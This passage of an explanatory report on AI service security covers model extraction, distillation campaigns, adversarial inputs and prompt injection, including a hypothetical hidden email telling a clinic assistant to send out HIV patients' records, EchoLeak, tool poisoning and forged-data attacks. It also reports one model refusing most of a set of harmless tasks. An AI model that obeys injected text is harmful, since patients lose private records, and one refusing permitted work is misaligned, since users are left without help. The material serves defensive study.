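An attacker who knew the whole design could still gain about 0.06 bits of information per guess, so learning each bit of a secret would take around 17 guesses. Because each verified account has its own count, someone who controlled hundreds of accounts could apparently get one undelayed guess from each. Mirage also depends on the provider labelling openings as sensitive, although Yan and Zhang recommend treating everything on a private service as sensitive by default.

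### What a confidential virtual machine leaves visible

A confidential virtual machine prevents none of these leaks by itself. It stops the host from reading its memory, but replies still have to leave it, and their sizes and timing are the same as on an ordinary server. The host also carries the virtual machine's network traffic, so the operator can observe it as easily as any internet provider could. A relay that hides the user's address from the operator still handles both that address and the encrypted reply. Unless the service pads its replies, the company running the relay could try to match topics to addresses.

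The cache attack also works on a perfectly protected virtual machine that serves several customers, because the attacker is one of those customers and only times replies. Yan and Zhang assume that the host is secure. A clinic with its own virtual machine would be safe from other customers' guesses, but it would have to pay for hardware that nobody else shares. Apple requires its servers to delete each request after answering it, which should also prevent users from sharing a cache of earlier prompts.

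Unlike an internet provider, the host can observe traffic between the processor and the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, warns that the host can time these exchanges because they pass through memory outside the protected boundary. It recommends making every exchange take the same time or adding random delays. Padding the replies would not protect against this timing or against a host that watches memory accesses.

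AI agents leave a further pattern because they call models many times during one task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only the encrypted traffic between a team of agents and their model to identify which of ten kinds of task the team was doing. Their accuracy reached 90.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the observer knew all ten kinds in advance, and every agent used the same small model on the researchers' own server, so the result may not carry over to a busy commercial service.

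The clinic can easily avoid much of the leakage because it answers emails, so nobody is watching the words appear. If it turns streaming off, each reply arrives in one piece, which hides the individual tokens and the drafting pattern but not the total size or the time taken. Padding every reply to the same few kilobytes would hide the size. Sending replies at fixed intervals would hide most of the timing, and few patients would notice the delay in an email.

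## Attacks made through ordinary queries

Padding and fixed sending times hide a service's answers from someone watching the network, but not from a paying customer, who is supposed to receive them. Secure computation guarantees only that nobody learns more than the output and whatever can be worked out from it. If the output is enough to work out the model's weights, a customer can obtain them even when the protocol works as designed.

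### A model copied in three encrypted queries

Model extraction means copying a model, or parts of it, from its answers to queries. Suppose a company sells clinics a small model that scores how urgently a patient's email needs a reply. It takes the number of days the patient has been ill and a pain rating, and computes

score = 2 × days + 3 × pain + 5

The company keeps the 2, 3 and 5 secret and runs the model under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). An attacker signs up as a customer. The encryption is the earlier toy scheme, with the key 7 and arithmetic modulo 101, except that the customer multiplies each input by 10 before encrypting it, so that rounding to the nearest ten after decryption removes the noise. To encrypt an input of one day, the attacker picks the random number 30 and noise of 1, computes 7 × 30 + 10 + 1 = 221, which is 19 modulo 101, and sends (30, 19). The server doubles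 the pair for days, triples the pair for pain and adds the two. It then adds the 5, also multiplied by 10, to the second number of the resulting pair.

| Days and pain | Ciphertexts the server receives | Ciphertext it returns | Decrypted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (5, 36) and (9, 63) | (37, 8) | 52 | 5 |
| 1 and 0 | (30, 19) and (12, 84) | (96, 37) | 72 | 7 |
| 0 and 1 | (20, 40) and (11, 87) | (73, 88) | 82 | 8 |

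With both inputs at zero, the score is the constant, 5. One day of illness alone raises it from 5 to 7, so the weight for days is 2. One point of pain alone raises it from 5 to 8, so the weight for pain is 3. The attacker now has the exact model and never needs to pay for another score. A linear model with 1,000 inputs would take 1,001 queries.

The correctness identity implies that the same three queries would also have copied the model without encryption. But the company could then have read the queries, and might have become suspicious when a clinic asked about a patient who had been ill for zero days and felt no pain.

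### What carries over to larger models

Many simple classifiers are linear models with one extra step. Logistic regression turns a score s into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and a customer who receives p can recover s by computing ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, a probability of 0.88 gives a score of about 2. Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this method in 2016 to copy models from the online prediction services of Amazon and BigML.

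A neural network has many layers with non-linear steps between them, so an attacker can no longer find the weights by solving a short list of equations. However, its answers still reveal some of its structure. The final layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are two internal numbers and four tokens. Whatever the prompt, the list of scores is then a mixture of the same two lists, say (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). One prompt might give (2, 1, 5, 5), another (1, 1, 3, 4), and another (3, 2, 8, 9), which is the sum of the other two. By comparing the answers, the attacker can learn that the model has two internal numbers at that point and recover the final layer up to a change of coordinates.

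In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on two of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, ada and babbage, and recovered the final layer of each for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The method does not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but The Next Web explains that a rival can also use it to approximate a model's capabilities without stealing weights or breaking into a server. The copy may be worse than its benchmark results suggest. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a White House memo warned of distilled products that appear comparable to the original on selected benchmarks at a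 fraction of the cost.

### Copying a classifier through FHE

*Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that copied a model running entirely on encrypted data. The target was a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, built with Zama's Concrete-ML framework. It returned only a digit, with no confidence score.

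The researchers played an attacker who knew the network's general design and already had 1,000 labelled images. They slightly brightened the pixels that formed each digit, encrypted the altered images and had the service label them. Over four rounds, each with brighter images than the last, they sent 4,000 queries. They then trained their own network on all 5,000 images, and it read 88% of digits correctly.

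The service's own model scored 96%, but on different images, so the gap between that score and the copy's 88% is only a rough measure of how much accuracy the copy lost. The paper also gives no result for a network trained on the original 1,000 images alone. Handwritten digits are easy to learn from few examples, so it is hard to tell how much of the copy's accuracy came from the service's answers.

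The paper argues more persuasively that the defences it reviews would not stop the attack. An ordinary service can store recent queries and flag new ones that are nearly identical, as the brightened digits were. An FHE server could also compute the distance between two encrypted images, but the result would be encrypted under the customer's key, so only the customer, who is the attacker here, could read it. Defences that look for odd activity inside the network, or compare the answers of two models, fail for the same reason. When the researchers trained the target on altered images, a common way to make a model harder to fool, the copies were slightly more accurate, at 89 to 90%.

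The owner can still test a suspected copy afterwards. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe methods in which the owner sends it inputs close to the original model's decision boundaries and checks whether it gives the same labels as the original. If the thief runs the copy under FHE, the owner is now the one sending encrypted queries, so the thief cannot read the test inputs.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

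The largest known extraction efforts have targeted ordinary, unencrypted services. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on answers from its model, Claude. It published new figures that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
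|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
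| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

Anthropic had already made a claim about Alibaba in June, involving 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the counts cannot be added together.

Anthropic made these attributions itself and claims high confidence in them, but it competes with these developers and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress the problem. Other American companies report similar activity. Google says it disrupted attempts by researchers and companies around the world to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. One group of more than 100,000 prompts was intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed. OpenAI gave no counts, but it told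 a US House committee in February that its efforts to block distillation had not ended it (Taipei Times, 2026).

As with other misuse, the pattern is visible only across many requests. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt looks harmless, but it arrives in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some requests really were ordinary. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

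Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind them. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. FHE would hide the text of the prompts but leave all of this visible. A relay like the one in Apple's Private Cloud Compute would hide the network addresses, and Apple's blind signatures would stop the service from linking requests to a paying account. A company that adopted all three would have very little evidence left for recognising a campaign.

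### Inputs chosen to mislead

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. If the attacker receives confidence scores, they can find such an input by trial and error. They make a small change to an image and ask the service to classify it. If the score for the correct answer falls, they keep the change. Otherwise, they try the opposite change or another one.

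*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) presents an attack of this kind designed for encrypted services. The attack changes the broad patterns in an image first, then the fine detail. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it produced a particular wrong answer in 94.22% of cases, with about 200 queries per image. On eye photographs, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes, it succeeded in 76.48% of cases with about 100 queries.

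Their defence, also called RobPI, adds random noise to the scores before the server returns them. The server can do this without decrypting anything. The attacker has to compare two answers that may differ only slightly, while an honest customer usually needs to know only which score is highest. If two scores differ by g and the noise added to each has standard deviation σ, the noise reverses their order with probability

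½ − ½ erf(g / 2σ)

where erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics. Suppose σ is 0.1. If an attacker's change lowers the score by 0.05, the noise makes it look like an increase about 36% of the time, and the attacker discards a useful change. If the correct answer leads the next one by 0.5, the noise puts the wrong one on top only about twice in 10,000 queries.

On CIFAR-10, RobPI used with a model trained to tolerate noise stopped 91.88% of attempts to force a particular wrong answer, compared with 56.33% for an earlier defence that added noise to the input. It stopped 63.36% of attempts to cause any wrong answer, so more than a third succeeded. On the eye photographs, it stopped 88.67% of attempts to force a particular wrong answer and 66.41% of attempts to cause any wrong answer.

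An attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers, which cancels some of the noise. Three repeats lowered RobPI's success rate from 91.88% to 83.52%. Five repeats brought it back to 91.98%, because the researchers allowed only about 300 queries per image, and repeats used up queries that the attacker needed to try new changes to the image. The tests therefore give little evidence of how RobPI would perform against an attacker who can send 3,000 queries per image.

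Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that a server in an encrypted service must not add any noise. The usual security model assumes that the server returns the exact result, and a dishonest server could alter results and use customers' reactions to recover their keys. Xue and colleagues could answer that a server which adds agreed noise is following the protocol, but the customer then has to trust the server to add only that noise. RobPI's noise is meant to leave labels unchanged, so it would also do little against the attack on the digit reader, which used only labels.

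### What answers reveal about training data

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to the correct answers for examples they were trained on. Suppose an attacker who knows Maria Lopez's details sends them to a service that predicts diagnoses, and it gives her real diagnosis a probability of 0.97. The attacker has also trained several comparison models on similar data, which give about 0.96 if her record was included and about 0.70 if it was not. Her record was therefore probably in the service's training data. If the company trained its model only on patients from an HIV clinic, her presence in that data reveals her illness.

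The attack works less well on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and usually on each passage only a few times. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran one of the strongest known attacks on language models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, it had less than a 70% chance of ranking a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model that a clinic has fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand emails would probably be more vulnerable.

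A language model can also reproduce its training text word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models from 2025 the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. A famous novel appears many times in the text that such models learn from, so the result does not show that an attacker could recover an email that appeared once.

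Encrypting queries does not make these attacks harder, and it stops the company from seeing that someone is asking for a whole novel.

### Defences, and which of them need to see the queries

A company can limit how many queries each customer sends without reading them. Apple's design could do this even for anonymous users, by limiting how many one-time tokens it gives each device. A limit would not stop the attack on the urgency model, which needs only three queries, but it matters more when an attack needs millions. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit of 100 a day would have forced the campaign to use about 30,000 accounts, and would have annoyed many honest customers. Anthropic had already found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts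 at once, so an attacker could probably get enough accounts.

An attacker learns less from each query when the output is coarser. Suppose the urgency model returned only "urgent" for scores of 17 or more and "not urgent" otherwise. An attacker could set pain to zero and search for the number of days at which the answer changes. Ten queries, each halving the range from 0 to 10, would locate the change at 6 days, to within about 0.01. Another ten queries with days set to zero would find the change at a pain rating of 4. The line between these two points separates urgent emails from the rest. The attacker still would not know the 2, the 3 and the 5, but could copy almost every decision with 20 queries instead of three.

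It is harder to remove detail from a language model's output, because customers are paying for the text. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model, but someone can still train one on the final answers.

Differential privacy protects the training data by adding calibrated noise that bounds how much one record can change the result. A training method M has this property, with privacy parameter ε, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

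P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding Maria's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that her record was used can never become more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure. That limit is 52.5% for an ε of 0.1, 88% for an ε of 2, and 99.97% for an ε of 8, which in theory is hardly any protection. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how far each example can move the weights at each training step and adding random noise to the total. In practice they use a slightly looser definition that allows a tiny chance of exceeding the bound.

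The noise that differential privacy adds during training makes the model less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with an ε of 2. Google found no detectable memorisation of the training data, but judged the model about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. The privacy bound covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a patient whose details appear in many emails would get weaker protection. Differential privacy also does not stop distillation, because a distiller wants what the model learned from the data as a whole.

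| Defence | Attacks it hinders | Does the service need to see the queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Query limits | Extraction, distillation and the search for adversarial inputs | No, it only has to count them |
| Coarser outputs | Attacks that rely on scores or full reasoning | No |
| Noise on the scores, as in RobPI | The search for adversarial inputs | No |
| Differential privacy in training | Membership inference and recovery of individual records | No |
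| Detecting similar or repetitive queries | Extraction and distillation | Yes |

Google advises AI model providers to monitor access patterns for signs of extraction, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Under FHE, a provider can monitor the number and timing of queries but cannot compare their contents. A program inside a trusted execution environment could compare them, but only by keeping a record of earlier queries, which Apple's requirement of stateless computation rules out.

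## Hostile instructions in documents and tool outputs

An attacker can hijack the clinic's assistant just by writing something it will read, whereas copying a model or fooling a classifier requires sending it queries, usually from an account. This attack, called prompt injection, places text in what a language model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. In the indirect form, the text arrives in an email, a web page, a document or the output of a tool, and the person using the assistant is honest and notices nothing.

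Encryption does not stop hostile instructions that arrive through a channel the assistant is supposed to read. The clinic wants its assistant to answer patients' emails, so the software decrypts each one and passes it to the model. In the correctness identity, the hostile text is part of x. If the unprotected model would respond to it by sending out patients' records, the protected model will too.

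### An "inherently confusable deputy"

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is separate from the Swiss centre of the same name, published an analysis of the problem in December 2025. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that engineers who know about SQL injection tend to draw the wrong lesson from it. (He is the centre's technical director for platforms research, and the agency does not disclose most surnames.)

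SQL injection works when a program pastes the text from a name field straight into a database command. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it reads like a command.

When a clinic uses a language model to read a patient's email, the model receives the clinic's instructions and the email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate place for data, and predicts the next token from all of them. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the email as data or train the model to prioritise the clinic's instructions, but this only makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the email. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

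David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. A clerk who fetches files from a locked records room for anyone with an official-looking note makes the same mistake. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it cannot reliably tell whose request it is reading.

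Designers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. David C advises them to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for it.

### One email to the clinic

Suppose a stranger emails the clinic to ask about opening hours and adds a paragraph addressed to the assistant, in white letters on a white background. In it, the stranger claims that an auditor needs the records of every patient on HIV medication and gives an address to send them to. Staff who open the email see only the question, but the model receives both parts as text.

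| What happens | Security check | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The email travels to the clinic's mail server | TLS certificate | Valid: nobody read or altered the email on the way |
| The clinic's software contacts the confidential virtual machine | Attestation | Valid: the approved code is running |
| The virtual machine decrypts the email | Authentication tag | Valid: the model receives exactly what the stranger wrote |
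| The assistant opens the patients' records | The assistant's login | Valid: it has permission to read every record |
| The assistant emails the records to the "auditor" | TLS certificate of the receiving server | Valid: nobody but the thief can read them on the way |

The clinic still loses its records even though every check returns the correct result. Signal's president warned about this kind of hijacking, and the encryption hides it from the cloud provider.

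The attack works only if the assistant can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The clinic's assistant has all three abilities because its job requires them.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of this kind involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and company files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked.

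The email was worded like an ordinary business message, so it got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions to put sensitive details into the web address of an image. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the details to the attacker. Microsoft had a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites, but the researchers found a form of link that the filter missed and an approved Microsoft service that would forward the request.

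The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used EchoLeak.

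Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. That seems too strong, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also let an email cause inbox data to be placed in a link, though there the user had to click the link. Researchers reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never appear in the records of the user's browser or their employer's security software. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of victims.

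### Tools that turn hostile

An assistant also reads what its tools send back. Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a program called an MCP server offers tools to the model. The server supplies a written description of each tool to guide when and how the model uses it. These descriptions become part of the model's prompt.

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that the poisoned text enters the model's context when the tool is registered, before anyone has used it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a simple version, in which the description claimed the tool would not work unless the assistant first read a particular private file. At the clinic, a calendar tool's description could make a similar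 claim about patient records. The assistant might then misuse its legitimate access to the records without using the calendar tool.

Reading a tool's description before approving it helps, but a server can change what the tool does after the user approves it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) calls this a "rug pull" and warns that servers in use may differ substantially from their entries in public registries. The clinic's software could store a hash of each approved description and ask for approval again if the description changed. That would catch new wording, but not a remote tool that began returning different results under the same description.

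In *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, Crosley points to a case of hostile text in a tool's output. Version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a testing library for Java, printed a destructive instruction when programmers built their software, using control codes to hide it from human readers. A coding agent reads this output to find out whether the tests passed. In the headline, Crosley names the library's maintainer as the attacker. If the release was signed, the signature would therefore have been the genuine one that a careful programmer looks for.

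### What a signature proves

A digital signature on a result shows that someone with a particular key signed exactly those bytes. A TLS certificate shows that the clinic is connected to the server named in it. Neither is evidence that the content is correct.

Suppose the assistant asks a pharmacy's system for a patient's current dose, and the system returns a signed answer of "50 mg" when the real dose is 5 mg. A pharmacist may have mistyped the dose, or an intruder may have changed the database before the system signed the answer. The signature is valid in both cases, because it only reveals changes made to the answer after signing.

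An honest service can also pass on text that a stranger wrote. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks in which the assistant, its tools and the services they connect to all work as designed. The hostile text imitates data that the model has good reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender, and contains no instructions.

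An email tool gives the model a list of records, each with a sender, a subject and a body. The mail service fills in the sender, while whoever wrote the email controls the body. An attacker writes a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with the hospital as its sender. The software still treats this text as the body of one email from the attacker, but the model may read it as two emails, the second apparently from the hospital and asking the clinic to forward Maria Lopez's file.

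Choi and colleagues describe the difference between this and ordinary prompt injection with two approximate equations. In a simplified notation, I stands for the instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and A for the attacker's text. The attacker can add A only to U. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves almost as if A were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

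In their new attack, it behaves almost as if A were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

Many defences try to teach the model not to follow instructions found in data. They do much less against false information in that data, because the model is still following the clinic's instructions and is only wrong about the facts.

Programmers normally prevent this kind of forgery by "escaping" punctuation. If the body contains a quotation mark, the software puts a backslash in front of it so that another program will not mistake it for the end of the field. Language models do not apply such rules exactly, and Choi and colleagues found that they often treat the escaped mark as a real boundary. Across six models, their attacks succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3% of attempts when the data was in JSON, a common format for such records, and in 33.3 to 100% when it had the structure of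 web pages. Against leading defences for agents, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

The researchers also attacked real products. A comment on the code-sharing site GitHub that appeared to come from a project's maintainer led the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run malicious commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

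The clinic can have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide which patient's record the assistant may open, using the sender's address from the mail service. A forged sender address in the body of the email would then have no effect on access, although it could still mislead the model about what to write.

### Filters and training against a determined attacker

Most defences try to stop the model from obeying hostile text, without limiting what the assistant can do. Spotlighting marks which text to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Some developers instead train the model to ignore injected instructions, or put a separate detector in front of it. Researchers often test these defences on a fixed list of known attacks, and the results tend to look excellent.

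In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some guard against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. In one method, a language model wrote variations of an attack, kept those that came closest to working and repeated the process. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the known attacks, but each let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%.

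Detectors did little better. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a routine company rule for rescheduling a meeting. A detector strict enough to block such text would also block a lot of ordinary office email.

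Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while in each case at least one person succeeded. The researchers still think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see how confident the detector was. A stranger who emails the clinic gets much less feedback. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic attacker who did not know which defence was in use, learned only how often an attack had worked, and had six rounds to improve it. On GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, PIGuard blocked every attack from the fixed list but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 12.6% of the fixed attacks and 33.4% of the adapted ones.

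How specific the user's request was also mattered. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" tells the assistant exactly what to do, while "do everything on my to-do list" means its actions depend on what the list contains. With no defence, the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request. With PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 54.2% of the open cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. Open requests, such as a clinic manager telling the assistant to deal with the morning's emails, are the riskiest kind but also save the most work.

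Newer models resist known attacks much better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on teams of agents built from each of five models, with no defence beyond the model's own training:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
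| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

The low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may only mean that it was too weak to carry out the attacker's task, since it also failed at most ordinary tasks. By contrast, the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are a real improvement. But Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in one test, possibly because it recognised features of a well-known security benchmark.

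A 1.5% success rate is high when sending an email costs almost nothing. If 100 different hostile emails each had an independent 1.5% chance of working, the probability that at least one would work is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. For GPT-5.5, none of 949 attacks succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as general immunity, because the attacks were not adapted to the model and other large tests with adaptive attackers have found weaknesses in every leading model tested.

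### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model's judgement. One of the first major designs of this kind was CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter.

The planning model receives the user's request but never the untrusted data. It writes a short program that lists which tools to use and in what order. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no access to tools. The interpreter runs the program and carries the data from step to step, so nothing in the data can add a new step.

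Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to answer Maria Lopez's latest email and copy in the pharmacy she mentions. The planning model might write these steps:

1. Fetch the latest email from Maria Lopez.
2. Have the quarantined model find her question and the pharmacy's address in the email.
3. Fetch Maria's record.
4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply from the question and the record.
5. Send the draft to Maria and to the pharmacy's address.

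If the email contains hidden instructions to send out every patient's record, only the quarantined model reads them. That model has no tools, and the plan has no step that opens other records, so the attack fails even if the instructions fully control the model's output.

The attacker could still try to change the details of a permitted step, for instance by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the pharmacy's. CaMeL handles this by tagging every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) says that the tags record where the value came from and who may read it, and that the interpreter checks them against a policy before each use of a tool. The draft contains information from Maria's record, which only Maria and the clinic's staff may read. The attacker's address doesn't belong to any of them, so the interpreter blocks the email.

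This is stricter than limiting which tools an assistant can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system may send email at all, an injected prompt can hide sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each message separately. The same check would also block the email to Maria's real pharmacy unless somebody had added the pharmacy to the list of permitted readers, which is one reason the design completes fewer tasks.

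Another reason is that the planning model has to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant can open an email and then decide what to do next, but CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every case, and even how each tool will format its results.

*SecureClaw* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026) present alternatives to CaMeL and report how many tasks their own designs can still complete. The table lists several designs that restrict what an agent can do. The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows are not directly comparable.

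| Design | Source of the test | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2% on average, down from 12.9% | 21.6 points fewer completed on a separate benchmark; 13.4 fewer with the two strongest models |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | None of 629 | 29 of 97 completed, compared with 59 for SecureClaw |
| DRIFT, on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ma and colleagues | 1.5% | Completion fell from 70.2% to 45.6% |
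| Progent and ROPE | Ma and colleagues | At most 11% for any kind of request | At most 7 points fewer completed |
| Bounded Agents | *Bounded Agents* | Not compared here | 13.9 points fewer in strict mode; 8.6 fewer when it could ask the user |

Several of these tests come from people with their own designs to promote. The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, and Ma and colleagues include the designers of ROPE. But Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and reduced performance the most on four of five models, which agrees with the other results. The loss was smaller with stronger models, which suggests that it will shrink as models get better at planning.

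The policies matter as well as the separation of the two models. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The same paper reports that several independent designs failed to handle a case in which the user asks the agent to read a document and do exactly what it says. If the document is hostile, recording where the instructions came from cannot help, because the user has told the agent to obey them.

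CaMeL also leaves the attacker some influence over what the assistant writes. Suppose Maria pastes a leaflet from a website into her email, and hidden text in the leaflet makes the quarantined model write 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The records stay safe, but CaMeL doesn't catch the wrong dose because the plan runs exactly as written and the reply goes to Maria, who is allowed to read it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that operate a computer screen, where checks did not reliably distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones.

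### When agents pass work to one another

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, and protecting each agent separately can leave their interactions unprotected. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the team to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

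The coordinator and the agent that read the database both treated the hidden instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model trusted the whole request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. A signature on the request would not have prevented this, because the request did come from the coordinator.

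The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by making the interpreter reject any instruction that contained a tool's output. This stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded against CaMeL in their main test. It also lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 with the two strongest models.

### Apple's advice to developers

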